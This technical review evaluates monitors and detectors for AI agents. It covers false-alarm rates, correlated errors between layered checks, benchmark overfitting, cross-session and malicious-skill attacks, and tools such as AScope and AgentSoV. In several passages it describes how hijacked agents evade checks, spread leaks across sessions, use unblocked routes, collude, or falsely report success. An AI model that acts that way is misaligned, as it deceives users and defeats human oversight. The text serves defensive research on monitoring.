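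*StepShield* (2026) reports the precision of a language-model judge with a 95.4% detection rate and a 5.6% false-alarm rate, similar to Agent-Sentry's. In its test set, where 8.1% of runs contain misbehaviour, 60% of the judge's alarms are correct. If only one run in a thousand contained misbehaviour, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make 1.7% of alarms correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also assumes that about 8% of runs contain misbehaviour. It takes this figure from studies of malicious user requests and acknowledges that it is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

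If one run in a thousand is an attack, a monitor's false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct. Showing that a monitor achieves this takes about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, and AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks.

False alarms on single steps also add up over a run, though not always as fast as independent errors would. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector with a nominal flag rate of 5% per tool call. The detector flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent, because the flags clustered in the same episodes.

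### When a second check helps

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second check on its own flags 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless runs. The company can choose to act only when both checks raise an alarm, or whenever either one does.

| Arrangement | Attacks flagged (of 10) | False alarms (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9.4 | 490 |
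| Both must flag, independent errors | 8.5 | 24 |
| Both must flag, second check repeats half of the monitor's false alarms | 8.5 | 245 |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 9.9 | 965 |

If the monitor and the second check make independent errors, acting only when both raise an alarm increases precision from 2% to about 26% but misses roughly one more attack. If both flag the same harmless runs, such as first payments to new suppliers, precision rises only to about 3%. Acting on either alarm also helps less when both checks miss the same attacks. If the second check misses every attack that the monitor misses, it adds only false alarms.

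Choosing a model from another company may not be enough to avoid this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of judge, and only small gains from using one after the other. The second paper covers grading against written criteria, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for attacks on agents.

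*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven defences against jailbreaks both separately and together. Judging by the separate measurements, the combination should have wrongly refused 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. More attacks also got through than predicted, wherever the data were precise enough to tell. Much of the overlap between defences disappeared after the analysis accounted for how readily the undefended model complied with each harmful request. Some attacks may therefore defeat several defences because they are hard to stop, rather than because the defences work alike. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested written rules and language-model judges on agents' actions and could not separate these two explanations either.

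Checks that use different evidence look more promising. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared a small classifier based on a run's structure with a language-model judge at detecting agents that wrongly reported success. Their scores correlated at only 0.41, each caught failures that the other missed, and combining them ranked runs better. For a payment, looking up the account in the bank's own records is probably a better second check than asking another model to read the same trace.

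### What a good score can hide

Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors on AgentDojo and on a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift. One simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. If 2% of runs were under attack, it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. The classifier's precision also depended on the choice of harmless runs, and would be 11.7% if all of them were ordinary but 3.9% if all were difficult cases.

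None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Yet a text classifier trained on some AgentDojo tasks and tested on others scored 0.996, because five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A program that only searches for those phrases scores 0.998. A detector with a near-perfect score may therefore have learned the benchmark's wording without learning anything about how hijacked agents behave.

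Meta's AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. On AgentDrift, however, it flagged 31.3% of harmless runs, about eight times the rate an operator would have expected from the AgentDojo result alone.

New tools can reverse the ranking of two detectors. A neural network that read the order of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936 when every tool was familiar, compared with 0.830 for a simpler detector that ignored tool names. With all the names hidden, the network's score fell to 0.674, while the simpler detector's stayed at 0.830. Training the network with some names hidden fixed most of the problem.

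Attackers who know how a defence works can weaken it, and only one of the eleven audited evaluations tested such attackers.

The benchmark can be faulty. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports that two leading language models approved an earlier version of its benchmark as sound. A simple statistical test then revealed a bias that invalidated three findings.

Test results also go out of date. *Beyond Component Testing* reviewed 262 papers on validating agent systems and found that 105 mainly evaluate behaviour, while only 14 mainly address whether a system stays valid over time. For most monitors, readers therefore can't tell whether the published rates would still hold after the next model update.

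### What tests of agent teams leave open

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. They found four gaps that limit what readers can conclude.

| Finding | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| 13 works calculate an attack success rate, with differing definitions | Whether a system with a lower rate than one in another study is safer |
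| 6 of 21 relevant works compare a team with a single agent | Whether working as a team made the failure worse |
| 42 works keep the team's membership fixed | Whether a defence still works when agents join or leave |
| 1 of 20 works that use full traces gives an explicit dependency graph | Which step led to the harm, and where a check would have stopped it |

Suppose researchers attack a team of five agents in 100 runs. Planted text convinces 150 of the 500 agents, at least one agent attempts a forbidden payment in 40 runs, and money leaves the account in 10. The attack success rate is 30%, 40% or 10%, depending on what the researchers count. None of these figures shows whether the attack usually failed at the first agent or the last, which a defender would want to know.

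The missing comparison with a single agent matters when a company decides what to buy. If the attack also succeeds in 40% of runs against one agent working alone, the company should protect that agent first. If it succeeds in only 5%, the exchange between agents is the problem, and checks on messages are more likely to help. Some failures, such as collusion, have no single-agent version. Yang and colleagues counted 36 works on failures of this kind, and only 12 tested whether the relation between the agents mattered by changing it.

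Fixed membership is realistic for a small team inside one company, but not for a network in which agents from other companies come and go. An attacker who can add agents freely can exceed any limit on the share of malicious agents, including the one-third limit on which a guarantee may depend. The two works that let membership change allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator, so neither tested how a system should admit or remove outside agents.

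A full trace may show that one agent read a malicious page, a second updated its memory and a third made a payment, but the order of events doesn't prove that the payment depended on the page. A dependency graph records which step used which information, and Yang and colleagues recommend testing the suspected path by replaying the run with one link removed. Without evidence of dependence, a company might put a resource-intensive check on a message that had no effect.

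### Open routes and missing evidence

Even an accurate check protects only the route it covers. An operator may block emails that contain confidential files, but the agent can still share those files through a cloud folder. Yang and colleagues point out that attacks can combine routes, entering through one channel, persisting in memory and gaining authority through delegation. Blocking one of those steps doesn't show that an attacker can't cause the harm another way. To show that, testers have to start from the harm, list every tool and handoff that could cause it, and try each one. Stopping an attack also doesn't undo the changes it has already made to memory or permissions.

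A monitor also cannot assess anything missing from its trace. If a tool's log contains only "file processed", the monitor cannot infer that the tool also sent a copy elsewhere.

Schneider's result showed that even a complete trace of one run cannot answer questions about information flow. To find out whether one company's prices influenced an agent's answer to another company, someone has to run the agent again with different prices.

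Xu tested whether language models can get around this limit. Monitors that only predicted the second run judged 50.4% of cases correctly, no better than guessing. Given an actual second run, the same decision rule judged 90.0% correctly. Replay is harder when the agent's output varies randomly, because the comparison has to ignore harmless differences. A narrow comparison missed 98.6% of leaks outside the channel it covered, while a broad one flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

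### Harm spread over several sessions

Many monitors start afresh with each session, so they can miss a leak that is spread over several. An assistant might read a secret setting on Monday, describe it in a weekly summary on Wednesday and send the summary to an outsider on Friday, and each session can look like normal office work.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three ways to detect cross-session attacks, using the same language model to judge 26 of them. For the harder version of the test, an automated process revised the sessions so that fewer looked harmful on their own.

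| What the judge reads | Attacks detected, original version | Attacks detected, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 |
| The complete log of all sessions | 23 | 13 |
| Either of these | 26 | 19 |
| Up to 50 selected messages from all sessions | 25 | 19 |

In the harder version, the judge missed six attacks in the complete log that it caught when it read sessions separately. The logs took up at most 15% of the text the model could accept, so nothing was cut off. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to the large amount of harmless text around the evidence. Selecting the 50 most unusual messages removed much of that text, but in one case it also removed evidence that the complete log had revealed. All the methods together caught 21 of the 26 attacks.

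The judge with selected messages raised no false alarms on 14 simple harmless cases and three on 14 difficult ones. With so few synthetic cases and only Claude models, the test is too small to rank the methods, but it does show that a larger context window does not guarantee detection.

Saved files can also carry an attack into a later session, as AgentWorm's configuration file does. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 270 cases with malicious skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents. Attack success ranged from 46.7% to 77.4% across seven models. In 53.0% of the evaluations, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so a user who checked only the requested work would have missed the attack.

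When an agent opens a saved file, SkillRelayGuard identifies the skill that produced it and adds a reminder that the file's contents are not permission from the user. Before the agent acts, a separate reviewer compares the action with the task and the original materials, then gives advice. In tests, attack success fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. However, the agent still makes the final decision and can ignore the advice. The attackers in these tests had to prepare everything in advance and could not react to the defence.

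### True statements that mislead together

Truthful reports can still lead a team to a false conclusion, as in research cited by Yang and colleagues. Suppose three agents report on a supplier. One says it delivered late twice in March, another that a competitor delivered everything on time, and the third that two customers have left the supplier this year. All three statements are true, and signed records could prove them. But if no agent mentions that the supplier made 400 deliveries in March and the competitor made three, the team may replace a reliable supplier with a largely untested one.

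A monitor would need access to the original records to find what the reports leave out, such as the total number of deliveries. Agents may also coordinate secretly, so their agreement is not always independent evidence.

### Linking agents' decisions to system events

One way to address missing evidence is to record more than the agent's own log. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, which combines an agent's messages and tool calls with operating system events. For example, a tool may report "file processed" when the operating system events show that its program opened a password file and then contacted an unknown server.

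AScope lines up the two sets of events by time and builds a graph of agents, programs, files and network addresses. A language model extracts sensitive items, such as passwords and personal data, from the messages and files. Each event receives a risk value that depends on the data involved, the type of operation and whether the destination is trusted. AScope then scores each path through the graph:

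path score = sum of (γ^age × event risk)

Here age is the time between an event and the end of the path, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and age is in seconds, an event 100 seconds before the end of the path counts for 37% of its original risk. Detecting harm that builds up slowly therefore requires a γ very close to 1. The highest-scoring paths go to another language model, which checks whether they fit the user's task, whether they send sensitive data to untrusted places, and whether they give an agent more privilege than it should have.

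Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios with several agents. It identified 55 of the 72 agents, programs, files and addresses involved in the attacks, with two false alarms, for an F1 of 85.3%. It did less well at recovering complete attack paths, finding 13 of 23 and reporting three wrong ones, for an F1 of 66.7%. A language model that applied the same policies to the raw logs reached an F1 of only 21.9% for the individual items, so the graph helps a lot.

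Cai and colleagues did not repeat the scenarios without the operating-system events, so the test doesn't show how much those events contribute. Every scenario contained an attack, so the false-alarm rate on harmless runs is unknown. One scenario, with about 2,000 log entries, took between 52 and 197 seconds to process, depending on the model. That is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for a check before each tool call.

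Another test of AScope used 645 AgentDojo runs, which have no operating-system records. Every run contained an injection, and the attack succeeded in 288. AScope flagged 98.6% of the successful attacks, but also 22.7% of the failed ones. AlignmentCheck, using the same language model, detected the same share of successful attacks and flagged only 9.8% of the failed ones. A security team might want alerts about failed attacks too, but AScope's broader analysis did not detect more of the successful attacks in this test.

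The two systems missed the same four attacks, and AScope also flagged every failed attack that AlignmentCheck flagged. Combining their verdicts would therefore have gained nothing. Acting on an alarm from either system would have given the same results as AScope alone, and requiring alarms from both would have given the same results as AlignmentCheck alone.

Operating-system records omit the content of many actions, and they may contain private information about people who use the same computer. Cai and colleagues advise collecting as little data as possible and restricting access to the logs.

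### Choosing where to watch

Examining every step of every agent is expensive, and some steps add little information. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapt a method that factories use to decide where to place sensors. They divide a run into stages, such as finding information, analysing it and writing the answer, and describe each stage with a list of numbers called its state:

state = F × previous state + B × input + H × error + noise

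F describes how much of an earlier deviation carries over, B the effect of new information, and H how an error at this stage changes the state. The software estimates F and B from runs without faults. Suppose an error of size 1 enters when an agent finds the wrong document, and each later stage passes on 90% of it. Two stages later, 0.81 remains, so a monitor can still detect it in the final answer. If a reviewing agent corrects all but 20% of the error, the monitor has to check an earlier stage.

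AgentSoV then selects the stages that best distinguish the possible sources of error. For example, the final answer alone may not show whether an agent found the wrong document or misread the right one, but adding the search stage's output can.

In recorded runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by a coordinator, observing 10% of the stages was as useful for finding the source of a failure as observing all of them. Runs from BFCL, a benchmark in which an agent calls tools one after another, needed broader coverage. More monitoring sometimes made the diagnosis worse. In another team, for example, hiding the output of either of two agents improved accuracy.

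The saving looks less impressive because the accuracy it preserves is low. Even with every stage visible, AgentSoV identified the responsible step in 39.3% of the Magentic-One failures and 37.5% of the BFCL failures. It also diagnoses runs already known to have failed and does not detect attacks as they happen. A stage that is of little use for diagnosing past errors might contain the only evidence of a new attack. An operator could therefore keep recording every stage and use AgentSoV only to choose which ones an expensive judge reads first.
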